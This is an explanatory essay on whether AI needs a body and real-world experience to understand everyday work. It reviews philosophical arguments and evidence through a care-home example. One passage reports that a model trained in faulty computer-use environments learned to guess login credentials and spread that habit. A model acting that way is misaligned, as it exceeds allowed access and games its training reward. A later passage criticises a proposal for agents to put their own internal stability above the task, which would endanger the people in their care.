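# Does AI need embodied, real-world experience to understand human work and everyday tasks?

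## What embodiment, grounding and human context mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether an AI system needs real-world experience, gained through a body and among people, to understand what people do at work and at home. The *necessity view* holds that it does. The *sufficiency view* holds that text, other recorded data and practice on computers can be enough without a body. The debate is much older than computers. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) contrasts Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume, who tied human thought to the senses, with Plato and Descartes, who did not. The question has become practical because employers now use language models for work that people used to do. These programs learn to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks.

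### A visitor at three

Suppose a care home manager asks a care assistant, just after lunch, to get a resident ready for a visitor at three. The resident had a stroke some years ago, has a stiff left arm and cannot stand. The manager's short request leaves out nearly everything the assistant needs to know.

*Human context* is what a person takes for granted in doing a task. Part of it is *physical context*. For example, a care assistant runs the tap over her wrist and can tell that the water is too hot for an older person's skin. When she lifts the person's stiff arm, she can feel from its resistance how far it will move that day.

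*Practical know-how*, in this case, means knowing how to dress someone who cannot stand. The sleeve goes on the stiff arm first, and the trousers go up in stages while the resident rolls from side to side. A training manual gives this order but is less helpful when the sleeve snags and the resident starts to cry.

The rest is *social and local context*, meaning who decides, what people expect, what one may say, and how things are done in this particular place. This resident dislikes the lilac cardigan her daughter gave her, but wears it when the daughter visits. She dislikes having a door left open. Her half-past-two tablet makes her drowsy, and the assistant can see that giving it at four o'clock would make for a better visit, but the assistant may not change the time herself. The nurse on duty has to ring the prescriber, though the rule may be different in another home.

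Jobs require different mixes of physical, social and local context. A payroll clerk needs hardly any physical context and a great deal of the other two, while a furniture mover needs roughly the opposite.

Much of what the assistant knows is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but do not, or cannot, put into words. Nobody wrote down the detail about the cardigan, but anyone on the corridor could explain it in ten seconds, and a system could learn it if somebody did. The feel of the arm is harder to explain, and the assistant might talk about it for an hour and still leave a trainee unprepared.

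### Bodies, words and the things words are about

*Embodiment* means having a body, physical or simulated, that senses the world around it and acts in it. A robot has such a body, and so does a figure that walks around in a physics simulation. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment more narrowly as "spatial presence in the physical world". This would exclude the simulated figure, although they also refer to virtual embodiment elsewhere in the paper.

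*Grounding* is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world that it is about. When a care assistant says "her bad arm", the words are about one particular arm. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a machine's symbols could be about anything in that way. The word "grounding" is now used more broadly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière count five uses, including tying representations to one another, to what a conversation partner means, and to a store of facts. They treat referential grounding, which ties a representation to the world itself, as the basic use. A chatbot that looks up a care home resident's file before it answers is connected to a store of facts, but that doesn't settle whether its word "arm" is about arms.

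A body is one possible source of grounding, but Ma and Narayanan argue that it is not the only one. Their argument is based on the *agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal and receives their results as input. A program that books a taxi through a website is an agent in this sense, though it has no body.

### How the systems of late 2026 learn

Both sides of the dispute often describe AI as "trained on text". That is literally true of a *text-only model*, a language model trained without images, sound or robot data. Such models are useful in experiments because they show what a model can learn from text alone. The leading commercial systems are *multimodal models*, trained on text and images, sound or video.

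OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form published under the European Union's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video as training data. Some of the audio and video was supplied as transcripts, captions or other descriptive text, so from a film of someone folding a sheet, the model may have received only the narration. OpenAI left unticked the form's box for other kinds of data, which would presumably include measurements of touch, force or joint position. The finished model takes in text and images and produces text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page.

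Companies then add human feedback and practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists instruction data, records of which answers people preferred, and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives scores and learns to favor what scored well. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's models learn to reason at length before they answer through reinforcement learning.

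Models do much of this practice in copies of ordinary software. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this field for the research group Epoch AI. In a typical set-up, engineers build a copy of a spreadsheet program and ask the model for a table of revenue by region. The model clicks and types, and an automatic grader compares the result with a reference solution. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and the interviewees now see fast growth in office tasks such as expense reports and customer records.

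A model that practises this way learns whatever earns a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use environments inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, which an office worker would be discouraged from doing. The habit spread to other computer-use environments before Anthropic removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

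Data about physical action can go into a separate model. Google DeepMind (2026), for instance, built Gemini Robotics ER 2 on its general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash and added data for reasoning about physical space and movement. So the best systems in late 2026 are fairly described as trained mostly on records that people made, plus practice on computers, rather than as "text-trained".

### Necessary in principle, necessary in practice, or only cheaper

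People who say AI needs real-world experience may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them.

The boldest claim is that experience is necessary in principle, so no system without it could understand, whatever its data. Chalmers states a claim of this type precisely as the sense-thought thesis, which holds that, necessarily, if someone thinks a thought at a given time, they were able to sense at that time or earlier. He argues against the thesis but words it generously. It allows a person who has gone blind to go on thinking about red, and it counts bodily senses, such as the sense of where one's limbs are. It also covers every possible thinker, not only humans. Chalmers grants that a human born with no working senses at all would very likely never come to think, but applying this point about human development to machines requires further argument.

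Chalmers rejects the thesis that all thought requires sensory experience. He sees no contradiction in a system that has never sensed anything judging that one plus one is two. But this example doesn't show that every concept is independent of the senses. Chalmers himself accepts that a concept like red can consist partly of sensory representation, and "too hot for her skin" seems much closer to red than to two in this respect.

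A more modest claim is that experience is necessary in practice. Other data could replace it in theory, but nobody has that data or can get it. Ma and Narayanan, who deny the bolder claim about intelligence, come close to accepting this one. They consider the objection that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for reality, and reply that this limit is practical, not theoretical. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise from embodied systems first.

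The mildest claim is that experience only makes learning more efficient. A care assistant might learn the feel of a stiff arm in a few weeks of shifts, while a system without a body might reach the same competence through an enormous quantity of film, measurement and description. On this claim, a body is helpful but never essential. Some cost estimates already exist for copying digital workplaces. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a copy of a website and, from one interviewee, about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack, the office messaging program. A faithful copy of a care home, including its residents, would be much harder to make.

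If a text-only model reliably worked out how to dress residents with stiff arms, the two bolder claims, about principle and practice, would be wrong about that task, but the claim about cost could still be right. If every current model failed, the claim about practice would gain some support, but the claim about principle would gain very little, since better data might fix the failure.

### Which experience?

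"Experience", like "needs", is a loose word. It can mean having a body, acting and seeing the results, or taking part in a community.

A body determines what someone can do with the things around them, as well as what they can sense. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes up the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordances, the possibilities for action that a thing offers. Whether a ledge is climbable or a handle graspable depends on what a given body can do. A cup on the left of the bed may be within the assistant's reach but out of the resident's. On this account, a model trained on any number of pictures of cups still has no body of its own to determine what is relevant.

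*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) emphasizes the timing of embodied experience. It draws on Lakoff and Johnson, who argue that movement and sensation shape human concepts as those concepts form. On this view, a camera or hand attached to a finished model would be added after its concepts had formed. The paper leaves open whether a system without this history lacks something or is merely a different kind of intelligence.

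An AI can act and see the results without a body, and the spreadsheet exercises give it many chances to do so. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that uses the internet, keeps files as its memory and tries to earn a certain sum in a fixed time by selling code fixes and small programs. The agent supplies all the ideas, while a cooperative human transfers the money, completes the online verification and gets the agent past tests meant to keep bots out. These errands require a person whom banks and websites recognise, but they hardly require a body.

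That is closer to the third meaning, taking part in a community. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a word as an entry in a codebook that a community maintains, and some of the experiments they review show how local the entries can be. When two people repeatedly described the same abstract figure to each other, the description shrank from a long phrase about a person skating with two arms stuck out in front to "the ice skater". In other experiments, drawings turned into arbitrary marks only when partners exchanged feedback, and people outside the pair could not read them. Care staff also develop local shorthand, so "one of her Tuesdays" may have a precise meaning on one corridor that staff on the next would not understand.

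A model that processes such exchanges afterwards takes no part in them, though models may now influence how people talk. Xie and Alanwar also report that words ChatGPT uses unusually often abruptly became more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release.

People usually get these kinds of experience together, which makes it hard to tell which of them understanding depends on. But some can occur without the others. The home's receptionist may know exactly who is allowed to sign for what without ever having dressed a resident. A warehouse robot has a body and sees the results of its actions, but nobody tells it about the cardigan.

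### What it would be to understand the job

"Understand" has at least three senses in this debate. One is performing well on new cases, such as giving sound advice or doing the right thing for a resident the system has never met, whose combination of problems appears in no manual. Another is having human-like concepts, so that "stiff", "heavy" and "embarrassed" relate to one another in the system roughly as they do for people. A third is felt experience, in which warm water feels like something to the system.

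*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) says that an AI without a body might describe "heavy" flawlessly and still have no real grasp of why a big empty box can be easier to pick up than a small lump of metal, since it has never felt weight or effort. If "grasp" refers to performance, the claim is not convincing, because a textbook can explain the difference in terms of mass and density. If it refers to knowing what lifting feels like, the claim is much more plausible but much harder to test. The paper also grants that much human knowledge is second-hand, like that of a child who learns about the hot stove from a warning.

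Most of the evidence concerns performance and concepts, because experimenters can measure these. They can count a model's correct answers to questions it has not seen before, or ask people and models which things are alike and compare the judgments. There is no agreed way to measure felt experience, and it is especially hard to assess in language models because they have learned from a vast number of people describing sensations such as a warm bath. Such a model should be able to describe warmth fluently whether or not it feels anything. Adding sensors does not settle the matter either. Chalmers distinguishes the input that a sense provides from the experience that may accompany it, and a camera plainly gives a machine only the input. Ma and Narayanan set consciousness aside altogether, treating it as a property of humans and not a requirement for intelligence.

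People's concepts differ from one another, which makes it harder to compare a model's concepts with human ones. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared their meaning. A model's concepts may therefore differ from the average person's no more than some people's do.

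A manager deciding whether to let a system plan the afternoon can act on evidence about its performance and, to some degree, on evidence about its concepts, since odd concepts tend to produce odd mistakes. Someone who holds that only a being that has felt cold hands can understand the job may be right in the third sense of "understand". The missing feeling would matter to the manager if it led to worse care for the resident, which is again a question about performance.

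## Arguments about whether words can have meaning without experience

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against understanding in machines is in *Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher Searle (1980). His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burned, the program can infer that he didn't eat it. Searle imagines doing the program's job himself in Chinese, which he cannot read. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to send out in response to others, based only on their shapes. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

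Searle argues that the man has everything a computer gets from its program but understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Some critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. A critic can reply that his head now contains a second system that does understand Chinese, without his knowing it. Searle objects that this assumes what it needs to prove. His objection is fair, but his own certainty that nothing in the man's head understands Chinese rests largely on how absurd the idea sounds to him.

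In another reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching symbols by their shapes. He concludes that the robot doesn't understand anything either.

Searle's argument therefore gives little support to the view that AI needs embodied experience to understand language. He thinks a computer lacks the causal powers of a brain and that adding cameras and motors wouldn't supply them, though he leaves open whether some other material could have them. On his account, a care robot that heard "lift her bad arm" and lifted it perfectly would understand the request no better than a chatbot.

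### The Chinese-only dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, shares Searle's worry but thinks the senses can help. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads to more unexplained words. Codebreakers can decipher ancient scripts in a similar way because they already speak a language and know the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no first language, even one with access to all of Chinese literature.

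Harnad reasons that if symbols got their meaning only from other symbols, they would never refer to anything in the world. Human words do, so some of them must be connected to things in another way, and he suggests sense perception. He doesn't require it for every word. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes by sight can read that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify a zebra the first time they see one. "Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

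On this view, text can still teach many meanings. A new care assistant, for example, can learn what a contracture is from a description that uses "joint", "stiff" and "bend". How much text can teach depends on how many words belong to the elementary set and how many of the others can be explained with them.

Chalmers's example of one plus one suggests that some elementary words, at least those for numbers, need no sensory grounding, which counts against the broadest version of Harnad's conclusion.

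Harnad aimed his argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he saw neural networks as part of the solution. But the network in his design learns from sensory input. A text-only model is a neural network that learns from words, so his question still applies to it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* takes its name from this updated version of the question, which replaces symbols with vectors, the lists of numbers inside a network.

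### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and one day it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never come across rope or coconuts, can only reply with the sort of praise it has seen before. Finally, a bear chases her, and the octopus cannot help when she asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks.

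Much of this debate depends on how meaning is defined. Bender and Koller define it as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across and concern something outside language. They conclude that a model trained only on form (the marks themselves) cannot learn this relation from any amount of text, because it has access to only one side of it. They also cite research in which infants learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television. This finding transfers poorly to machines, which are trained on far more language than infants hear.

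The bear story was also a poor forecast of how language models would perform. When Bender and Koller gave the islander's request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Their training text includes camping guides, while the octopus overheard only two people. But Bender and Koller held that the amount of text did not matter, because people keep saying new things and a system without meaning would have to memorize endless responses.

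Calling the whole argument refuted would be premature. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from text plus other data, to the extent that those data reflect speakers' intents. Their argument therefore applies strictly only to text-only models, which the leading systems no longer are.

Bender and Koller imagine a model that gets English text and separate photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They consider the task hopeless. Anders Søgaard, whose argument Xie and Alanwar summarize, thinks a model can probably learn what words refer to from raw text, because patterns in which things occur together are stable across languages and media. The model might then use these patterns to match the text to the photographs, much as a person can fit an unlabelled map over an aerial view.

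Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, programs that learn to translate from two unpaired collections of text. They admit that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest in reply that accurate translation may not require understanding, but anyone who accepts this reply is no longer predicting how well the programs will perform.

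### What assertions in text can teach

Bender and Koller's other example is a model that reads all the Java code on a public website and then has to run a program. They concede that unit tests complicate this example, because published code includes these short checks, in which a programmer states what a piece of code should produce. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much meaning a learner could acquire from such assertions. Ordinary English also contains assertions of this kind. For example, a reader can learn from "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

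Their imaginary learner gets more help than any real text provides. It can ask an oracle, any finite number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it uses the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second procedure must then decide, from the representations alone, whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both are allowed. If this procedure is always right, the learner has *emulated* the language's meaning. It has learned which expressions are equivalent, without necessarily knowing what they are about.

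Emulation is possible for every language that is *strongly transparent*, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example. To process "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals "2+6". The first string that does is "8", so the learner stores "2+6" under "8". It later stores "5+3" under "8" too. Because context never changes a value in this language, the shared entry means that the two sums match everywhere. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression it started with.

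For example, a small program might check whether a number is below a secret limit, which may be infinite. The learner has to find out whether the result of the check always equals "true". It tries 10, then 1,000, then 1,000,000, and the oracle confirms a match each time. The limit could be infinite, but it could also be 1,000,001, in which case the match fails at the next number. Wherever the learner stops, a limit just above the largest number it tried fits the answers as well as an infinite limit does. So no finite set of questions is enough for this whole family of languages.

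This result is limited in scope. Context-dependence alone does not make emulation impossible. If the numbers can go no higher than a million, the learner can find the limit in about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range. The definition also allows no errors, a standard that no care assistant meets. The proof applies equally to learners with bodies. A robot that watched the program run a million times would be left with the same two possibilities, because its evidence would also be finite.

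Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, but they expect them to be harder, partly because a word such as "that" can depend on circumstances the text never mentions. This dependence is a better reason for adding a camera than the theorem is. For example, when a resident says "not that one" from her bed, her words don't identify which cardigan she is rejecting.

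In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on small language models trained from scratch. The training text paired logical formulas that had the same truth value. Using the internal states of a model built like GPT-2, a simple classifier was 98.8 percent accurate at telling whether two new formulas had the same value. When the researchers altered the language so that a symbol's surroundings could reverse its value, accuracy fell to 79.9 percent. The drop was smaller, from 97.0 to 91.1 percent, when they asked the model directly for a formula's value.

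Without trivial lines stating that a formula equals itself, the classifier did no better than chance. These models are tiny by present standards, so their absolute scores hardly matter now. The comparison suggests that shifting meanings are harder to learn from text, but far from impossible.

### Meaning through other concepts and other people

Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among other concepts, and that meaning doesn't depend on reference, the link between a word and a thing. If text reveals much of that role, a model trained on text can capture important aspects of meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't ground directly in perception either. Piantadosi and Hill add that nobody can tell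 from a model's training data whether it has meanings, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that even simple word-vector models, which represent each word as a list of numbers, correlate significantly with human ratings of how concepts relate.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) challenges this view in the case where it seems strongest, the word "and". On a conceptual-role account, understanding "and" consists of following a rule. One may infer "she is dressed and has had lunch" from "she is dressed" and "she has had lunch", and may infer each of those from the combined sentence. The paper grants, for the sake of argument, that language models follow this rule, but still denies that their "and" means anything.

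The same paper describes a concept's role as its part in a person's reasoning *or in guiding her actions*, which seems more damaging for everyday words. A care assistant who judges water "too hot" turns on the cold tap. A text-only model can make the inferences that go with "too hot" without having that link to action. So someone who accepts Piantadosi and Hill's theory may still think the model lacks part of the concept.

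Other defenders accept that meaning requires reference but deny that each speaker must have direct contact with the thing referred to. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because their community has a history of using the name. Hilary Putnam's example, which Xie and Alanwar retell, is a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech but still uses "elm" correctly, since experts can tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports, that models may inherit reference in much the same way from the people who wrote their training text. The weak point is whether training on a community's text is enough to make a model part of that community.

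In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about things in the world even though the model has no body. The connection comes from the model's causal and historical relations to the world, because people who are in touch with things write the text and people also correct the model through feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not go as far as saying that the model understands. Reference, on this account, is a fairly modest achievement. Someone who has only read about contractures can refer to them without being ready to dress a resident who has them.

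Reto Gubelmann's *Pragmatic norms are all you need* (2024) goes further and denies that the symbol grounding problem applies to language models. Ma and Narayanan group his paper with Coelho Mollo and Millière's as an argument that models can connect their output to the world without a body or several senses. The norms in his title are shared standards for using words properly. If meaning depends on these norms, then whether a system's words have meaning depends largely on which norms it can follow. For example, it is improper to tell a colleague "the water's fine" without having checked, and a text-only model has no way to check.

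Yonatan Bisk and colleagues take the opposite side in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), arguing that shared experience of the world makes utterances meaningful. Bender and Koller credit them with working out how a learner can pick up more facets of meaning as it gets more kinds of information beyond text. Ma and Narayanan read them as requiring a body but accepting a virtual one.

### Solving the grounding problem or going around it

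Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They compare how people and models get from a question to a claim about the world. A person consults and interprets written material, and can also observe the world directly. A model trains on written material and produces more text, which a person then interprets. In their account, the model has no direct experience and relies on content that people have already grounded.

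They say this arrangement succeeds when the model's answer is sound, meaning that every claim in it is one that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable content. Formally, P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*), where *h* is the asker's situation. Any claim outside P_human(*h*) is a hallucination, even if it is true, while a false claim that the human sources support counts as sound. A vague prompt makes the standard harder to meet. If "can she have it at four?" could be about either of two residents, a safe answer contains only what holds for both.

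Floridi and colleagues largely agree on the facts with people who believe in inherited reference. Both think that a text-trained model is linked to the world through human beings, but they disagree about whether that link can count as the model's own. For practical purposes, what the link covers matters more than whose it is. Many people have written about dressing someone after a stroke, but the model has no information about the lilac cardigan until somebody types it in. A system with a thermometer on the tap fits this account less well, because it receives readings that no person wrote.

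### Four properties of intelligence

Ma and Narayanan ask about intelligence instead of word meaning. They collect five published definitions of intelligence and extract four properties from them: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent with all four properties satisfies all five definitions, and then ask what each property requires.

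Motivation requires ranking situations as better or worse for some goal. Symbols alone don't provide this ranking, so an agent has to get it from something in its surroundings, which requires grounding. Animals get a ranking from the need to survive. Ma and Narayanan regard survival as one very difficult, long-running goal, and think a rich enough goal in a digital environment could also provide a ranking.

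Prediction, in their view, needs neither grounding nor a body. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.

To understand causes, an agent must act and see what changes. This requires an environment with consistent rules, which software can provide. Learning from experience also requires a way to value outcomes and a method for reaching better ones. Human ratings can provide a basis for valuing outcomes. As examples of a method, proponents of this view cite programs that became superhuman at chess and Go through trial and error.

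They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. The claim about bodies follows if the four properties are sufficient for intelligence and an agent can have them all in software. The claim about grounding needs a further premise, that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, which they assert without much argument. The chess example also makes learning look easier than it often is, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a care home has no agreed way to score how well someone helps a crying resident with a snagged sleeve.

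### The concession about physical intuition

They consider the objection that physical intuition requires a body. They reply that this may be true, but that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. In an appendix, they add that an AI could in theory acquire physical intuition from recordings, since some systems have learned about gravity from images alone. They concede that this would be extremely inefficient, and that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" to acquire it.

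The concession barely weakens a thesis about intelligence in general, but it matters much more for everyday tasks. Ma and Narayanan treat intelligence as mastery over one's environment, and they don't require a digital agent to have physical intuition because its environment isn't physical. That reasoning doesn't cover an agent that has to work in a bathroom. For washing and dressing a resident, the concession brings their position even closer to the practical form of the necessity view.

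Their reply to Dreyfus and Polanyi, who doubted that symbols or words could capture all human knowledge, doesn't overcome this objection. They cite the sampling theorem, which states that a continuous signal can be reconstructed without loss from measurements taken at twice its highest frequency. The theorem is correct, but someone has to take the measurements. If nobody has put a sensor on a stiff arm, the theorem can't be used to recover the arm's resistance.

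The concession doesn't apply to all human work, however. It barely applies to payroll, and planning the resident's afternoon is a mixed case. The planner needs to know that dressing her takes twenty-five minutes and tires her out. These are physical facts, but staff can write them down, and an agency scheduler who has never dressed anyone uses such facts every day. We can't learn from Ma and Narayanan's argument where written facts are not enough or how often that spoils the plan.

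### What such arguments can settle

Arguments of this kind can settle whether experience is necessary in principle, either through one coherent case of understanding without it or through a sound proof that such understanding is impossible. Nobody has such a proof for everyday language. Merrill and colleagues' theorem covers an artificial family of languages, and Bender and Koller's argument depends on a definition of meaning that Piantadosi and Hill reject. In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the participating language-technology researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. More thought experiments seem unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

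The arguments are much less useful for predicting how well a given system will perform. Searle assumes from the start that his room answers questions as well as a native speaker would, so his view does not predict that a machine will fail, and a machine's success would not refute it. Harnad writes in a note that grounding is strictly a problem for modelling minds, and that engineers would have no reason to ask for more if ungrounded symbols gave them all the performance they wanted. But he suspects that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Engineers can test this by building systems with and without the extra senses and giving them the same work.

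## Arguments from unwritten know-how, bodily needs and the amount of data

Some arguments for the necessity view do predict where machines will fail. The oldest of these concerns know-how that nobody has written down.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they do it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. To correct a given tilt, they steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Memorizing this rule wouldn't teach someone to ride.

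The roboticist Martin Hebert gives a more everyday example in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Someone whose knee hurts in the morning walks a little differently that day without having to think about it.

Hubert Dreyfus used this kind of observation to criticize AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs of the time worked from explicit facts and rules, but Dreyfus, drawing on the philosophers Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, argued that skilled people mostly respond to a situation directly, which he later called skilled coping. He and his brother Stuart described how a learner driver changes gear at set speeds, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine. If the brothers are right, interviewing experts is a poor way to build a program, because experts can only recite rules they followed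 as beginners and have since dropped.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs computers had taken over. He argued that programmers could automate a task only if they could spell out its steps. Bookkeeping and repetitive factory work met that condition, so computers displaced many people in the middle of the pay scale. Managers and designers kept their work, as did cooks, cleaners and home health aides, because nobody could write down the judgment or adaptability these jobs need. Autor's argument fits the payroll clerk and the care assistant well.

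The usual reply is that a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules, because knowledge that people can't put into words may still leave a record. English speakers say "her lovely old lilac cardigan", not "her lilac old lovely cardigan". Few could explain why, but language models picked up the order from text that followed it. Polanyi himself described a similar case, in which a witness who can't describe a suspect's face can often produce a likeness by picking out the right nose and mouth from a police collection of pictures.

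Autor knew about this workaround and had doubts about it. He noted that a toilet and a traffic cone both look somewhat like a chair, and that it takes some thought about human anatomy to see that the cone would make a bad seat. Current multimodal models easily recognize this, presumably because their training data contains so many pictures and descriptions of people sitting.

The argument from know-how therefore depends on whether a given piece of know-how leaves traces in anything that people record. Training manuals give the order in which to dress someone with a stiff arm. A film would also show the timing, such as how long the assistant waits before she rolls the resident over. Neither records how hard she pulls on a snagged sleeve, though the film gives hints, because she slows down and watches the resident's face. Sensors could measure the force, and companies have begun to collect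 roughly this kind of data. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that the robotics company Generalist trains on about 500,000 hours of physical interaction, recorded by devices that people wear during everyday tasks. Office know-how leaves many more traces. From customer-support chats, for example, software has picked up habits of the best staff that nobody explicitly taught it.

### Why the easy things are hard

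The roboticist Hans Moravec described a related pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already play checkers and solve intelligence-test problems, but they couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. *Moravec's paradox* is that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has built these skills into the brain, where they work without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people still do it slowly and badly, which makes it look harder than it is.

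If Moravec is right, text is a particularly poor source for the oldest skills, because people rarely write about what they do without effort. For example, care plans don't mention that when a resident moves to the window, her arm moves with her.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, uses Moravec's paradox to criticize today's AI systems. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, contrasts programs that pass the bar exam with a ten-year-old who can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without lessons, and a 17-year-old who can learn to drive in 20 hours. The driving example is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, although their software needed far more than 20 hours of driving data. That difference in data supports only the mildest version of the necessity view, the one about efficiency.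 Moravec expected robots to catch up as computers got faster, so his paradox is better read as a rough guide to the order in which machines acquire skills.

### A body with needs

Dreyfus answered the point about learning from examples in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his book, where he asked what would make neural networks generalize as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns. A network trained on a hundred examples of residents flinching could group them by time of day, by the color of the garment or by which joint was moving. Dreyfus thought that a network might need human desires and emotions, and a body that can be hurt in the same ways as ours, before it would group cases as we do without being told. Language models are evidence against this as a general claim, because they generalize in recognizably human ways on many subjects, but it could still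 be true of flinches.

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues make a newer argument of this type in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), published in *Neuron* in April 2026. They divide embodiment into an external part, interacting with the world, and an internal part, "the persistent modeling of an agent's own internal state". In animals, the internal states include hunger, temperature and blood sugar, which the body has to keep within narrow ranges. Kadambi and colleagues regard signals about these states as fundamentally different from data such as images or sound, because an organism that fails to control these states dies. They point out that AI researchers have worked mostly on the external part, through robots and simulated agents.

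Kadambi and colleagues argue that models have none of the bodily representations behind a person's response to a dinner guest who asks, "Where is the salt?" The person works out that the guest wants the salt passed, and also knows where her own hand is and how to grip the shaker. But a language model can easily work out that the guest wants the salt. The example is more convincing for the reach and the grip, which belong to external embodiment.

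They also describe a perceptual test that uses point-light displays, which show a person as about a dozen dots at the joints. Gemini 2.0 mistook one such image for a constellation. Some later models recognized the figure, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed when the researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees. In UCLA Health's press release, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’*, the researchers attribute people's success to a lifetime of moving around in a body. The release also mentions that newborns can recognize these figures, which weakens that explanation because newborns have never walked. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better architectures to fix such failures, and if a model can pass the test without internal states, failing it is poor evidence that the model needs them.

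They propose giving models variables such as energy, thermal stress and arousal, which would change over time and alter what the system is rewarded for. The UCLA release lists uncertainty, processing load and confidence. McNulty (2026) adds in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that the researchers don't want to replicate human neurobiology. Ordinary software can track all these variables, so the proposal requires a body only in a loose sense, and someone who holds the sufficiency view could accept it.

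Kadambi told McNulty that today's systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives". This overlooks the scores that models receive in training, though a finished model doesn't suffer from its mistakes. The researchers also expect internal states to make AI safer, which is doubtful. One of their proposed tests would score agents on how well they keep their internal state stable, by resting or looking for food, even when this conflicts with their task. A care robot that behaved this way might stop to rest while lifting a resident, which would be unsafe.

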